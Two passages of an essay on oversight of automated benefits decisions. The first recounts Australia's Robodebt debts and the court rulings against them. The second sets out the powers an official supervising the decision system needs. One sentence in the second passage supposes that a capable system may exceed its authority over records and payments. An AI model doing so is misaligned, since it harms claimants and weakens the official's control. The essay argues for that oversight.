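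Even a good appeals process may correct one case without changing the rule that caused the error. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple program rather than AI, spread people's annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment from those whose benefits then looked too high. Tribunal rulings in 2017 found that such debts had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal, and the rulings weren't published, so the scheme continued until 2019. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. Each time an appeal succeeds, whoever runs the benefits office's machine should have to look for similar claims and reopen them without waiting for the claimants to complain.

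That person needs the authority to stop the machine, see which version decided each claim, and require the contractor to disclose enough for her to explain a refusal. She also has to limit which records and payments it can access, since even a capable system may exceed its authority. If the warehouse worker was wrongly refused, she should be able to pay him before anyone settles who was at fault. The office can recover its losses from the contractor later if the contract allows.
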